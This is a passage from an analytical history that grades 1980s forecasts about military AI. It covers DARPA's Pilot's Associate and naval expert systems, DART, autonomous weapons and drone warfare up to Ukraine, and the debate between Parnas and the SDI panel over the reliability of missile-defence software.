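The expert-system target was missed because of labour as much as speed. At MYCIN's pace, writing 30,000 rules would have taken more than 1,200 person-years. The planners knew that extracting knowledge from specialists was the slowest part, and they expected programs to acquire it directly from experts, text and data. But computers could not yet read well enough to do that. In 1987 Frederick Hayes-Roth of Teknowledge, one of the two companies that DARPA had paid to build general expert-system software, gave the goal as 10,000 rules or more. By 1992 he was making no predictions about speed.

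### Five experts in one cockpit

Early studies of the Pilot's Associate led to a design with five expert systems, for mission planning, the state of the aircraft, the tactical situation, tactics and communication with the pilot. In February 1986 Lockheed won a $13.2 million contract to lead one team, and McDonnell Aircraft won an $8.8 million contract to lead another. Both companies contributed half the cost because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the air force's next fighter.

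Lockheed demonstrated its version in a cockpit simulator in March 1988. The Good Science Project reports that it dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares. Thirty minutes of flight took 180 minutes of computing, so the system ran at a sixth of the required speed. Computers that doubled in speed every two years would close that gap in about five years, and the managers expected small enough machines by 1993. A second demonstration followed in November 1989, with less reliable sensor data and faster software. According to DARPA, that phase produced a version that would run in real time.

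The harder problem had appeared when Lockheed's engineers first combined the five systems. *DARPA’s Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) describes how the team had used detailed engineering methods to make sure the systems communicated properly, and they did. But each system followed its own strategy, so the pilot got conflicting advice. To take an invented example, the tactics system might recommend turning towards an enemy aircraft while the mission planner recommended turning away to save fuel, and both could be right by their own rules.

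The team's answer was a "plan and goal graph", a shared map of the pilot's possible goals and the actions that would serve each one. The software inferred the pilot's plan from his actions, and all five systems then worked towards that plan. This was a real advance, and it came from trying to build the whole assistant. But nobody still had a general method for recognising a manoeuvre and working out where it would leave the two aircraft, which is a serious gap in a program that advises on air combat.

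Carl Lizza and Sheila Banks, the project's air force managers, wrote in 1991 that the project had often needed technology that did not exist, including ways to reason under uncertainty, model the pilot and check that a knowledge-based system was safe to use. The project wound down at about that time, although according to DARPA there were further tests with F-15 pilots in 1992.

DARPA's 1997 review counts the Pilot's Associate as a success and reports that elements of it were going into the F-22 fighter. But Brachman and his co-authors, who are not hostile to DARPA, write that the difficulties prevented delivery of the capability. The two accounts are compatible, because techniques from the project could go into the F-22 even if the assistant that the planners had forecast was not delivered.

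### The navy's systems

The navy got more from its money, partly because it started with the easier tasks. It split the work into a system for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and another for the carrier USS *Carl Vinson*. The headquarters system was to have five expert systems. The first, FRESH, monitored the readiness of the fleet's ships and helped assign them. DARPA and the navy set up a test room near the operations centre and fed it the same live data. Officers tried each version there and told the developers what was wrong with it. By 1987 FRESH was doing in 90 minutes work that had taken the staff 15 hours, and the navy was using it routinely.

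A tenfold saving in routine use is the best result in this part of Strategic Computing. But FRESH dealt with friendly ships, whose condition the navy could learn by asking. Work on the second expert system, which would compare American and enemy strength, began in August 1987, nearly a year late. Work on the other three, which would simulate campaigns, write operational plans and help with strategy, had not started by then. These three were much closer to what the planners had promised in 1983.

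The shipboard system went aboard the *Carl Vinson* in early 1986. The navy was convinced of its usefulness after fleet exercises that May, and an improved version sailed on a six-month tour of the western Pacific, although it could not keep up with events in real time. Much of the knowledge it needed was secret, and its developers at Carnegie Mellon neither had security clearances nor wanted them. Twice a year they sent a new version to a navy laboratory in San Diego, which added the real data. The laboratory removed the data before sending the system back, so the developers had to guess what the data looked like and test their work on made-up examples. The Good Science Project considers this a small sacrifice for having such good researchers, but it seems a larger one for an expert system, whose value lies almost entirely in its knowledge.

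DARPA tried again in the late 1990s with Command Post of the Future, a project to build a planning environment for commanders and their staffs. The first design had modules for reasoning, planning, speech and gesture. Brachman and his co-authors report that the developers reduced the design to a set of shared displays on which officers could work together, and the army adopted that as its command system. The software was useful, but officers still had to draw the inferences themselves.

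### DART and the thirty-year investment

DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, was the most famous military AI program of the period, though it was not one of the three planned applications. DARPA's contractors built this logistics planner in weeks during the build-up to the Gulf War of 1991. The 1983 planners had mentioned logistics as another possible use of the technology behind battle management. A military transport plan is essentially a large table of units, cargo, routes and dates. DART let planners change the table on a screen and quickly check whether the available ships and aircraft could carry out the plan. It handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at a time, and it took hours to produce plans that had previously taken weeks.

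DARPA later said that DART alone had more than repaid the agency's thirty years of investment in AI. If DARPA had spent $14 million on AI every year from 1961 to 1983, and the $44 million planned under Strategic Computing every year from 1984 to 1990, the total would be $630 million. The Gulf War cost about $60 billion, so a saving of that size is conceivable.

The repayment claim usually appears without a calculation, and any figure depends on what one assumes the planners would have done without DART. Curiously, DARPA's 1997 review has an entry for the Pilot's Associate among the technologies the agency had passed to users, but none for DART. There is good reason to believe that DART was useful and fast, but the repayment is unproven. In any case, DART scheduled the movement of friendly forces, as FRESH had monitored them, and did not have to predict what an enemy would do.

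### Why the parts arrived before the whole

Speech recognition had an advantage over the advisers because the right answer is known. Anyone can compare a program's output with a transcript and count the errors, and the program can improve by learning from more recordings, but there is no equivalent record of what an admiral should have done. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, credits faster computers and the help of linguists for the success of speech and language work. Both mattered, but the computers helped because there was a statistical method that could use them.

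The advisers also had faults that nobody could find by testing each part separately. Five expert systems form ten pairs, and any pair can disagree even if each system passes its own tests. Some missing abilities, such as reasoning about the geometry of air combat, were not on the planners' list of components, so no one had set a date for them. The planners had insisted on tests at realistic scale to try to guard against such surprises. They correctly expected the applications to expose the gaps but allowed too little time to fill them.

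They had also counted on reusable expert-system software. Teknowledge delivered its version late, and it did not work well enough for the applications. The head of research at the other company, IntelliCorp, left in October 1987, and his staff each worked on their own part of the product without anyone making the parts connect. Developers of the military systems had to write their own software for each job.

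The budget cuts of 1986 may partly explain why the shipboard system was slow, because they left the battle management projects without the parallel computers they had expected. Spending on AI itself fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million and recovered the next year. More money might not have stopped five programs from contradicting one another.

Some people had expected trouble. Salisbury quotes the computer scientist Severo Ornstein and his co-authors, who in 1984 attributed the plan to "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism" and a habit of exaggerating in scientific proposals. Other observers feared, more specifically, that one missed breakthrough would cause everything that depended on it to fail. They were partly right. The lack of general expert-system software hurt every application, but FRESH went into service without it and speech recognition was hardly affected.

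### Cockpits and headquarters since then

Several pieces of the Pilot's Associate are now ordinary equipment. The F-35 combines data from its sensors into a single picture. Eurofighter Typhoon pilots can give spoken commands after recording samples of their voices, but they do not use speech for weapons or anything critical to safety. Since 2014, American F-16s have carried a system that pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react. The air force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Early warning of failing parts has worked less well. For years, the Pentagon's testers complained that the F-35's diagnostic system raised far too many false alarms.

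AI for air combat tactics has advanced in a direction the planners did not propose. In a DARPA simulator contest in August 2020, a program from the small company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none. The program had learned from a vast number of simulated fights, and the simulator gave it its opponent's exact position. Similar programs began flying the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The safety pilots on board the X-62A did not have to take over during the fights, and DARPA did not say who won.

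These programs can do the geometric reasoning that the Pilot's Associate lacked, and they learned it without hand-written rules. But the 1983 planners wanted programs that would help the pilot, "not replacing but complementing" him. A Swedish trial in 2025 came closer to that aim when a program from the German company Helsing flew a Gripen E fighter against another aircraft at long range and told the pilot when to fire. There is no well-documented case of such a program flying a fighter in combat.

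The nearest equivalent to the commander's system in today's headquarters is Maven, which American forces and NATO use. It merges satellite images, drone video and other data and marks possible targets. American forces used it in February 2024 to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, with people checking its suggestions. The chief technology officer of the US Central Command said at the time that software that went on to propose an order of attack or the best weapon had often done worse than people in exercises. In figures published that year, Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 84 per cent for American soldiers, and it did much worse in snow.

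Since 2023 suppliers have added large language models, so officers can question these systems in plain English and ask for summaries and draft plans. In March 2025 the Pentagon commissioned Thunderforge, a system close to the one described in 1983. It uses language models to draft plans and test them in simulations for the Pacific and European commands. In an American air force experiment reported the same year, software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the staff took about sixteen minutes to produce three. The general who described the experiment said that not all of the software's options were workable.

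The most serious reports of error come from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew that about one in ten of the identifications was wrong, and that they sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-check information. As the magazine described it, Lavender scored people by their resemblance to known militants and was not a language model. The 1983 planners wanted their system to explain its rankings to the commander, but an officer who spends only 20 seconds on a name has little time to consider an explanation.

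### Three grades for each adviser

Both advisers have a due date of 1993, when the plan's charts end. The component grades summarise the targets above that each adviser needed most.

| Adviser | Components | Complete system in tests | Use in combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's Associate | Partly right: cockpit speech came nearly on time, large rule bases did not | Partly right: all five systems ran together in a simulator, without reliable tactical advice | Wrong: no aircraft is publicly known to carry the whole assistant |
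| Battle management | Right but late for speech and language, wrong for rules | Partly right: software now proposes and simulates plans, but not all are workable | Partly right: software finds and ranks targets, while people still decide on the plan |

The combat grade for the Pilot's Associate is strict, since combat aircraft do carry several of its parts. But a pilot who gets a fused picture from one system, a voice menu from another and an emergency pull-up from a third still has to combine them, and the planners had promised to relieve the pilot of that work. The grade for battle management is more likely to change, because much of the evidence is secret and a single well-documented campaign could settle it. Both forecasts were wrong about mechanism in the same way as the vehicle forecast, since the functions that now work best, from speech to air combat, rely on programs that learned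 from data rather than hand-written rules.

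## Weapons that find their own targets

DARPA expected the technology behind the pilot's assistant and the carrier commander's system to take over some of the fighting, as well as help people to fight. Early in the 1983 plan, the planners wrote that instead of simple guided missiles or remotely piloted vehicles, the United States "might launch completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" on far-ranging reconnaissance and attack missions. They gave no date, but they expected the technology to emerge over the coming decade, so 1993 is the fairest due date.

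Forecasts of this kind combine three changes: more accurate weapons, vehicles without crews, and software that chooses targets. Any of these can happen without the others, so each needs its own grade. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, already existed in 1983. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, in service since 1979, listened for submarines and released a torpedo when it heard one. This was possible because the mine only had to recognize submarines, whereas the forecasters of the 1980s expected machines to choose among many kinds of target on a crowded battlefield.

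### The Defense Science Board's seven applications

In January 1983 the Pentagon asked its panel of outside advisers, the Defense Science Board, what future supercomputers could do for the armed forces. Joshua Lederberg, the geneticist whose reasoning was built into DENDRAL, chaired the board's task force. Its 1984 report, *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies*, lists seven applications with the highest military payoff: warfare simulation, battle management, electronic warfare, autonomous vehicles, ballistic missile defence, the Pilot's Associate and logistics management. The task force favoured uses that the services could introduce early or in stages.

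The most original argument was for simulation. John Cushman, a retired general, argued that modern war on land, at sea and in the air had no real experts, because nobody had fought one. Realistic simulations would let officers gain that experience, and engineers could then question the officers who did well and turn their answers into rules. For electronic warfare, the argument was that planning had become too complex for a human staff, which had to match hundreds of jammers to the day's targets without drowning out friendly radios, a mistake the task force called electronic fratricide. Autonomous vehicles would go where commanders did not want to risk a crew, or free expensive craft such as submarines for other work.

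The task force acknowledged that the technology had far to go. A laboratory demonstration used 10,000 facts and 100 rules and could take a day to respond. A system on which lives depended would need 10 million facts and 10,000 rules, and would have to respond in a second. The members could imagine computers 10,000 times as fast, which would cut the demonstration's day to about nine seconds, but a real system would also have to handle the extra facts and rules. Rules had until recently cost about $1,000 each, and at that price 10,000 would cost $10 million. The members warned that nobody knew exactly how to give a vehicle the vision it needed, and that slow progress in machine intelligence would hold the work back more than slow hardware would.

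Members could not agree on how soon any of this would happen, so they signed the appendices individually. Charles Herzfeld, a former director of DARPA, and two co-authors wrote the appendix on autonomous vehicles. They expected demonstration aircraft by the early 1990s if the services gave enough support. A reconnaissance aircraft would interpret its own images and change its route accordingly, and an attack aircraft would loiter over the battlefield and strike high-value targets independently. According to the main report, members still disagreed about whether such vehicles would be useful in combat.

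### Robots for the Army, and a war without soldiers

The Army had already commissioned its own study, the National Research Council's *Applications of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence to Reduce Risk and Improve Effectiveness* (1983), which recommended a set of applications, eight by the Defense Science Board's count. According to the National Academies Press' *Assessment of Individual Army Programs*, a committee that reviewed the Army's progress in 1987 judged that most of the projects would need at least 10 to 15 years to become effective field equipment at the planned level of funding. The committee thought it might take five years with enough money.

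The committee members had watched DARPA's vehicle avoid hay bales on flat ground near Denver, and concluded that remote control was the answer for the immediate future. They were most enthusiastic about an armed robot that a soldier steered through a fibre-optic cable. They wrote that large numbers of cheap, expendable anti-tank robots could offset the Soviet advantage in tanks and change American nuclear strategy. *Robots on the Battlefield*, a 1985 trade article, was also cautious. It called for robots that an army could sacrifice in the first onslaught, but expected many years to pass before a robot could seek and destroy targets fully autonomously.

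Frank Barnaby, a British nuclear physicist, believed that warfare could become completely automated within 20 or 30 years, or by 2006 to 2016, according to Publishers Weekly's notice of his book *The Automated Battlefield* (1986). Machines and computerised missiles would fight without direct human intervention. Barnaby did not welcome this. He asked how machines would distinguish combatants from civilians, and whether letting them kill "with nonchalance and without regret" would bring a new barbarism. He preferred forces built purely for defence.

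### Ogarkov's argument

The most influential forecast came from the Soviet Union. In May 1984, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff until that September, told the army newspaper *Red Star* that progress in conventional weapons was making many of them global in reach and "almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction". *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War* (FitzGerald, 1986) traces how he arrived at this view.

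Ogarkov argued that more nuclear warheads would be of little military use. Both superpowers had so many that whoever struck first would suffer an annihilating reply, and he thought it impossible to keep a nuclear war limited. Meanwhile, electronics was improving non-nuclear weapons. In 1983 he had singled out "reconnaissance-strike complexes", which link sensors, command posts and long-range precision weapons so that a force can hit a target soon after finding it. He expected fighting to spread over whole countries at once and the opening period of a war to matter far more. He also expected the near future to bring weapons based on "new physical principles", a phrase that other Soviet commanders applied to lasers and particle beams.

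Accuracy could substitute for nuclear yield because the distance at which a blast destroys a given target grows roughly with the cube root of the amount of explosive. By this rule, a weapon that typically misses by 3 metres needs a hundredth of the blast radius of one that misses by 300 metres, and so about a millionth of the explosive. Ten kilograms landing 3 metres from a parked aircraft could do the same damage to it as 10 kilotons landing 300 metres away. The calculation works only for a small target in a known position, not for a city or for an army whose location is unknown.

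FitzGerald points out that Soviet writers often described American doctrine as a way of discussing their own plans, so it is hard to separate what Ogarkov expected from what he wanted Moscow to buy. A later study released by the Department of Defense nevertheless credits the Soviet military as perhaps the first to argue that a new revolution in warfare had begun.

### From the Gulf War to the drone war

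The Gulf War of 1991 seemed to demonstrate Ogarkov's idea. Radar aircraft tracked moving Iraqi columns, and guided bombs destroyed bridges, bunkers and individual tanks. Yet only about 8 per cent of the munitions that coalition aircraft dropped were guided. The share reached about two-thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Work and Brimley argued in *20YY* (2014) that guided weapons and the networks behind them had let American forces dominate conventional land combat for decades, and that this advantage was eroding as other states and armed groups acquired them.

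Crews began to move out of the aircraft after 2001, when the United States first fired missiles from a remotely piloted Predator in Afghanistan. People still flew these aircraft and chose the targets, sometimes from thousands of miles away. IEEE-USA InSight cites an estimate by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that drone strikes killed about 9,240 people, including as many as 1,400 civilians. On the ground, American forces entered Iraq in 2003 without robots and had 12,000 by 2010, according to Common Dreams' *The Age of the Killer Robot is No Longer a Sci-Fi Fantasy* (2010). Most were remotely controlled machines for bomb disposal and scouting. The same column cites a military forecast that autonomous robots would be the norm in battle within 20 years, the same forecast Barnaby had made 24 years earlier.

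Loitering munitions, which circle over an area and dive on what they find, brought machines that chose their own targets into use. Israel's Harpy, developed in the late 1980s, searches for radar signals and attacks the transmitter without human approval. According to a book from ABC-CLIO, no nation had fielded a fully autonomous lethal platform except for defence. Harpy is a fairly strong counterexample, although, like CAPTOR, it recognises only one kind of target. The US Air Force wanted something closer to Herzfeld's attack aircraft. Its LOCAAS, a small jet-powered missile, used a laser scanner to search an area for vehicles of particular shapes. The air force tested it in the early 2000s but never put it into service.

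In 2020, Azerbaijan used Israeli loitering munitions and Turkish armed drones to destroy much of Armenia's armour and air defence. In 2021, a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions in Libya could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that one had killed anybody in that mode.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 increased the scale of drone warfare. Ukraine acquired about two million drones in 2024 and planned to buy 4.5 million small first-person-view drones in 2025. These cost roughly $500 each, and a pilot steers each one into its target using the view from its camera. Russia launched more than 50,000 long-range attack drones and decoys at Ukraine in 2025, many of them derived from Iran's Shahed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in January 2026 that Russia had suffered nearly 1.2 million casualties in the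 war and Ukraine 500,000 to 600,000. By early 2025, Ukrainian officials attributed about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides to drones.

President Zelensky later said that drones accounted for more than 80 per cent of the Russian targets destroyed, with about 820,000 hits recorded on video in 2025. These figures probably exaggerate the drones' contribution, because Ukrainian units earn points towards new equipment for hits they can prove on film, and artillery shells don't carry cameras. But the Royal United Services Institute, an independent British research group, also attributed 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to small drones, even though 60 to 80 per cent of first-person-view drones failed to reach a target.

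### Who chooses the target now

In Ukraine a person still selects the target for most drones. In the most common form of autonomy, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and software then steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often worst. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Only about 10,000 of the drones that Ukraine bought in 2024, or one in 200, used AI. The number has grown since, but there is no public count of drones that select their own targets.

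In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence examined a Russian drone, the V2U, and said it could search for and select targets on its own, using a commercially available Nvidia processor. If that is correct, autonomous attack on varied targets has reached the battlefield, though on a small scale and with unknown reliability.

Armies want this software because of jamming. In 1987, the National Academies Press committee wrote that better target sensors would partly free a robot from constant contact with its operator. That reasoning has held up better than the idea that thousands of expert rules would make autonomous weapons possible. The V2U and the guidance modules recognise objects with neural networks trained on images.

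Barnaby's question about civilians also mattered, though not in the way he put it. UN monitors found that short-range drones had killed almost 400 civilians in Ukraine by April 2025. A UN commission concluded the next month that Russian drone units around Kherson had deliberately attacked civilians. Human operators controlled the drones and could see whom they were attacking, but this did not prevent the killing.

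| Change | Forecast | Due | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Ogarkov: conventional weapons gain reach and destructive power | No date; already under way in 1984 | Right |
| Precision | Ogarkov: they become almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction | No date | Partly right: against some single targets |
| Crew leaves the vehicle | DARPA: far-ranging attack vehicles in the air, at sea and on land | 1993 | Right but late: air 2001, sea 2022, land about 2024 and only at short range |
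| Crew leaves the vehicle | Army review: most robot projects need at least 10 to 15 years | 1997–2002 | Right |
| Machine chooses the target | Herzfeld: demonstration attack aircraft | Early 1990s | Right but late |
| Machine chooses the target | DARPA: "completely autonomous" vehicles on complex missions | 1993 | Partly right: some drones, in limited use |
| Machine chooses the target | Barnaby: warfare completely automated | 2006–2016 | Wrong |

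The delay ratios for crewless attack are 1.8 in the air, 3.9 at sea and 4.1 on land. Herzfeld's is a little over 2, and Barnaby's is at least 1.3 even if we allow him the full 30 years. Barnaby's grade is the least secure because he forecast only that war "could" be automated, not that it would be. But no army has shown that it could fight a fully automated war. The 1985 trade article correctly expected a long wait.

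Ogarkov's comparison with nuclear weapons deserves the split grade. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and used them to attack strategic bombers at their bases, destroying perhaps ten, a job once meant for nuclear missiles. But the opening strikes of 2022 did not decide the war, and years of precise strikes on Ukraine's power stations have not forced it to surrender. Laser weapons were only beginning to enter service in the 2020s.

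### Toys, numbers and new users

The forecasters assumed that big contractors working for rich states would build such weapons. *Robots in Warfare*, a 1989 trade article, lists Martin Marietta, Hughes, General Dynamics and General Motors among the companies involved in military robotics, with Cray and IBM supplying computing. But the small drones used in large numbers in Ukraine were developed from hobby racing drones and camera drones, and many of their motors, batteries and radios come from Chinese factories that serve hobbyists.

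The Defense Science Board looked elsewhere because it did not expect military uses of machine intelligence to emerge promptly from "the unguided marketplace". Strictly speaking, it was right, since the market took three decades. But the task force also accepted the common view that existing computer designs would reach fundamental limits by the end of the 1980s, after which cheap growth in computing power would need new materials and architectures. That forecast was wrong, as ordinary silicon chips kept getting cheaper and better for decades, first in personal computers and then in telephones. Eventually, a processor that could recognise a tank cost a few hundred dollars.

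The Army's reviewers had asked for large numbers of weapons, but they did not foresee who would build them or how quickly the designs would change. The task force also anticipated jamming. In its appendix on electronic warfare, Robert Everett and James Croke expected the field to grow for several decades and described radio bands in which 5,000 signals might switch on or off every second. They also warned about fratricide, which is a frequent complaint in Ukraine, where friendly jammers disrupt friendly drones. But they imagined aircraft carrying expensive jamming equipment on planned missions. By 2023 Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and the Royal United Services Institute blamed jamming for many of the losses.

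In 1987 the Army's reviewers called optical cables unfit for field use because their range was short and the enemy or the user could easily cut them. Since 2024 both armies in Ukraine have avoided jamming by flying thousands of drones that unreel 10 kilometres or more of optical fibre behind them. The objections were sound, since the fibres do snag and break, but they matter less for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars and has to survive only one trip.

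Low prices also let armed groups and weaker states fight this way. Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters over Mosul in 2016 and 2017. The Houthis in Yemen have used drones and missiles against Saudi oil facilities and Red Sea shipping. Ukraine, with hardly any warships, drove much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet from its main base with missiles and remotely steered boats. In late 2025 the United States deployed its own drones modelled on Iran's Shahed, at about $35,000 each. Ogarkov and DARPA had both written about a race between two superpowers, and neither expected a superpower to copy an Iranian weapon.

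### Would the weapons make major war less likely?

DARPA made its boldest claim about war at the end of the plan's summary, where it wrote that the new systems would give the United States ways to defend itself against massed forces, and that these defenses could "raise the threshold and diminish the likelihood of major conflict".

The claim that these weapons would make war less likely cannot be graded. NATO and the Soviet Union never fought, but the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, before any of the promised systems were in service, and nuclear deterrence could also explain the peace. Even without these complications, the peace would be weak evidence. Suppose the chance of a war between the superpowers had been 2 per cent a year without the new weapons and 1 per cent with them. The chance of 43 peaceful years would then be about 42 per cent without the weapons and 65 per cent with them,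 so peace would be only about one and a half times as likely with them.

In Ukraine, drones have made it extremely dangerous to gather tanks or infantry within 10 kilometres or more of the front, which is roughly what DARPA and the Army's reviewers hoped for. This has slowed attacks but has not ended the war or deterred Russia from continuing it. Drones may also encourage smaller wars. The ABC-CLIO book, which counts American strikes by remotely piloted aircraft in at least a dozen countries, argues that having the means to strike eroded the prohibitions against doing so. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. Most had causes unrelated to drones, so the count does not refute DARPA, but it doesn't support the idea that such weapons have made war rarer either.

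## Missile defence software and nuclear decisions

On 23 March 1983, seven months before DARPA published its plan, President Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His speech led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for shooting down ballistic missiles, partly from space. Critics called it Star Wars. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), a history of one group of those critics, puts the programme's cost at $22 billion over eight years.

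A government team under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, studied whether such a defence was feasible. The study covered battle management and data processing as well as sensors and weapons, according to a summary from the Reagan Library (2025). The timings in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), a report by SDI's advisers on computing, explain why software mattered. A missile is hot, large and fragile while its engines burn, but that lasts only several minutes. It then releases about ten warheads, and perhaps decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Air resistance finally separates the light decoys from the heavy warheads, but by then the defence may have only 40 seconds left.

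If, hypothetically, 1,000 missiles each released ten warheads and 90 decoys, the defence would have to track 100,000 objects, decide which were dangerous, assign weapons to them and check whether each shot had worked. DARPA's 1983 plan described missile defence as an extreme case that would probably need "almost complete reliance" on automated systems, even though the decisions would be complex and unpredictable.

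### Parnas's argument

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, resigned from SDI's panel on battle management computing on 28 June 1985. He had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft and did not object to weapons research. In eight short essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he argued that the software would never be trustworthy.

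He began with the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. A slightly heavier load bends a bridge slightly more, so engineers can test a few loads and calculate the rest. Software has no such continuity. One unusual combination of inputs can produce a completely different result, and a large program has far too many combinations to test. His case against SDI then went as follows:

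1. Programmers have to build assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys into the software, but the enemy can change both on the day of battle.
2. An attack may destroy any combination of sensors, computers and communication links, so programmers cannot know what equipment the software will have or how much work it will face.
3. Nobody can test the whole system under realistic conditions before a nuclear war.
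4. The war would be over before anyone could find and repair a fault.
5. Large programs become reliable only through use and repair. Programmers flew to navy ships by helicopter to fix software, and left debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam.

So nobody would have good grounds for confidence in the system, even if it happened to work. Parnas also made a stronger claim. He wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect the next 20 years of research to change that.

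He rejected AI as a solution in a separate essay. He had seen excellent work in AI in the sense of getting computers to solve problems that had needed human intelligence, but each program used methods specific to its problem. He thought AI in the sense of expert systems was dangerous. The rules people gave were inconsistent and incomplete, and developers added a new one whenever the program failed, so nobody could predict the next failure. Expert systems also needed experts, and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. The Defense Science Board proposed making up for the lack of experts by training people in simulations, but the accuracy of the simulated decoys would depend on guesses about the real ones.

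Parnas did not expect mathematical proof to help either. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and he found it inconceivable that anyone could prove even a small part of the SDI software correct. John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, disagreed, writing in a draft reply, *Computing for SDI* (1985), that no law of computer science prevented the verification of even the most complex programs. McCarthy turned out to be right about size. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a machine-checked proof for the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines long, and proofs have since covered much larger programs. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and Parnas had also pointed out that nobody could write a reliable specification for the SDI software.

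### The panel's reply

The panel that Parnas had left, which became known as the Eastport Study Group, finished its report in December 1985. Its members concluded that the software was feasible with technology that could be developed "within the next several years". But they expected the software to contain errors, did not think AI would be enough by itself, and judged that the contractors' designs they had reviewed would probably fail. The contractors had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as an addition worth less than 5 per cent of the cost.

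The Eastport Study Group wanted to simplify the software by changing the system it controlled. Groups of satellites would fight mostly on their own, instead of relying on a central computer to track every object, while a central command would keep authority and an overall picture. The panel calculated that close coordination, for example to stop two weapons from shooting at the same target, improved performance by only about 20 per cent. On that estimate, accepting some wasted shots was better than writing much more complicated software.

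Loose coordination was also supposed to solve the testing problem. The panel pointed out that nobody had tested the whole American nuclear force either. If one type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 per cent to hit in a war, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. If parts of a defence were equally independent, engineers could test a few and infer how the whole would perform.

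Layers that run identical software may not fail independently. Suppose a defence has three layers, each of which stops 80 per cent of the warheads that reach it. If the layers fail independently, 0.8 per cent of warheads get through (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), or 80 out of 10,000. But if one unexpected type of decoy defeats two of the layers completely, 2,000 get through. Testing each layer against known decoys would not reveal this problem. The panel recommended many simulations and independent checks, which would help, but the people writing them would still have to guess what the enemy might do.

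The estimate of 20 per cent also applied less generally than it seemed to. In *SDI* (1988), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, described a plan to defend selected targets, starting with those facing the fewest warheads. In its example, 500 targets face one warhead each, another 500 face three each, and the defence has 1,000 perfect interceptors for the 2,000 warheads. If the defence picks warheads at random, about 312 targets survive. If it coordinates, it can save all 500 targets facing one warhead and use the remaining interceptors to save 166 of the others, for a total of 666. Coordination more than doubles the number saved, but it requires the kind of information sharing that the Eastport panel wanted to limit.

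The two sides also had different goals in mind. Parnas judged the system against Reagan's promise. The panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, but hoped that by 2000–2010 a defence could be good enough that no Soviet planner could be reasonably sure an attack would succeed. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, SDI's managers had never adopted the goal of a leakproof shield, though many people thought they had.

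The office was closer to Parnas on reliability. It found a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war, and defined such a failure as losing at least 90 per cent of its performance. Telephone networks had become dependable only after long use and many changes. SDI officials replied that Minuteman missiles and the navy's Aegis ship defences had also entered service without complete testing. The comparison with Minuteman is weak because its missiles do not have to coordinate with one another, though the comparison with Aegis is better. In *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also rejected the office's finding.

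SDI's designs moved in the direction the panel had recommended. The Department of Defense's *1990 Report to Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* called Brilliant Pebbles one of the programme's biggest recent breakthroughs. These were to be small interceptors in orbit, each with its own sensors and computer. Outside reviewers had found no technical "showstoppers". But SDI "was never built", as its critic Jacky writes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*. The Soviet Union collapsed, President George H. W. Bush reduced the aim to stopping limited strikes, and the Clinton administration closed the programme in 1993.

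### Missile defences since then

Smaller missile defences have provided some evidence on this argument. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, a fraction with no exact binary form, and lost about 0.000000095 seconds at each count. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the error was about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the system searched for the missile in the wrong place. The designers had expected the battery to run for only a few hours at a time. The army had already written a correction, but it did not reach Dhahran until the next day.

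This was a strong example of the problem Parnas described, a wrong assumption that appeared only in combat. There was time to repair the software because the war lasted for weeks. In 2003, Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft after mistaking them for missiles, killing three airmen.

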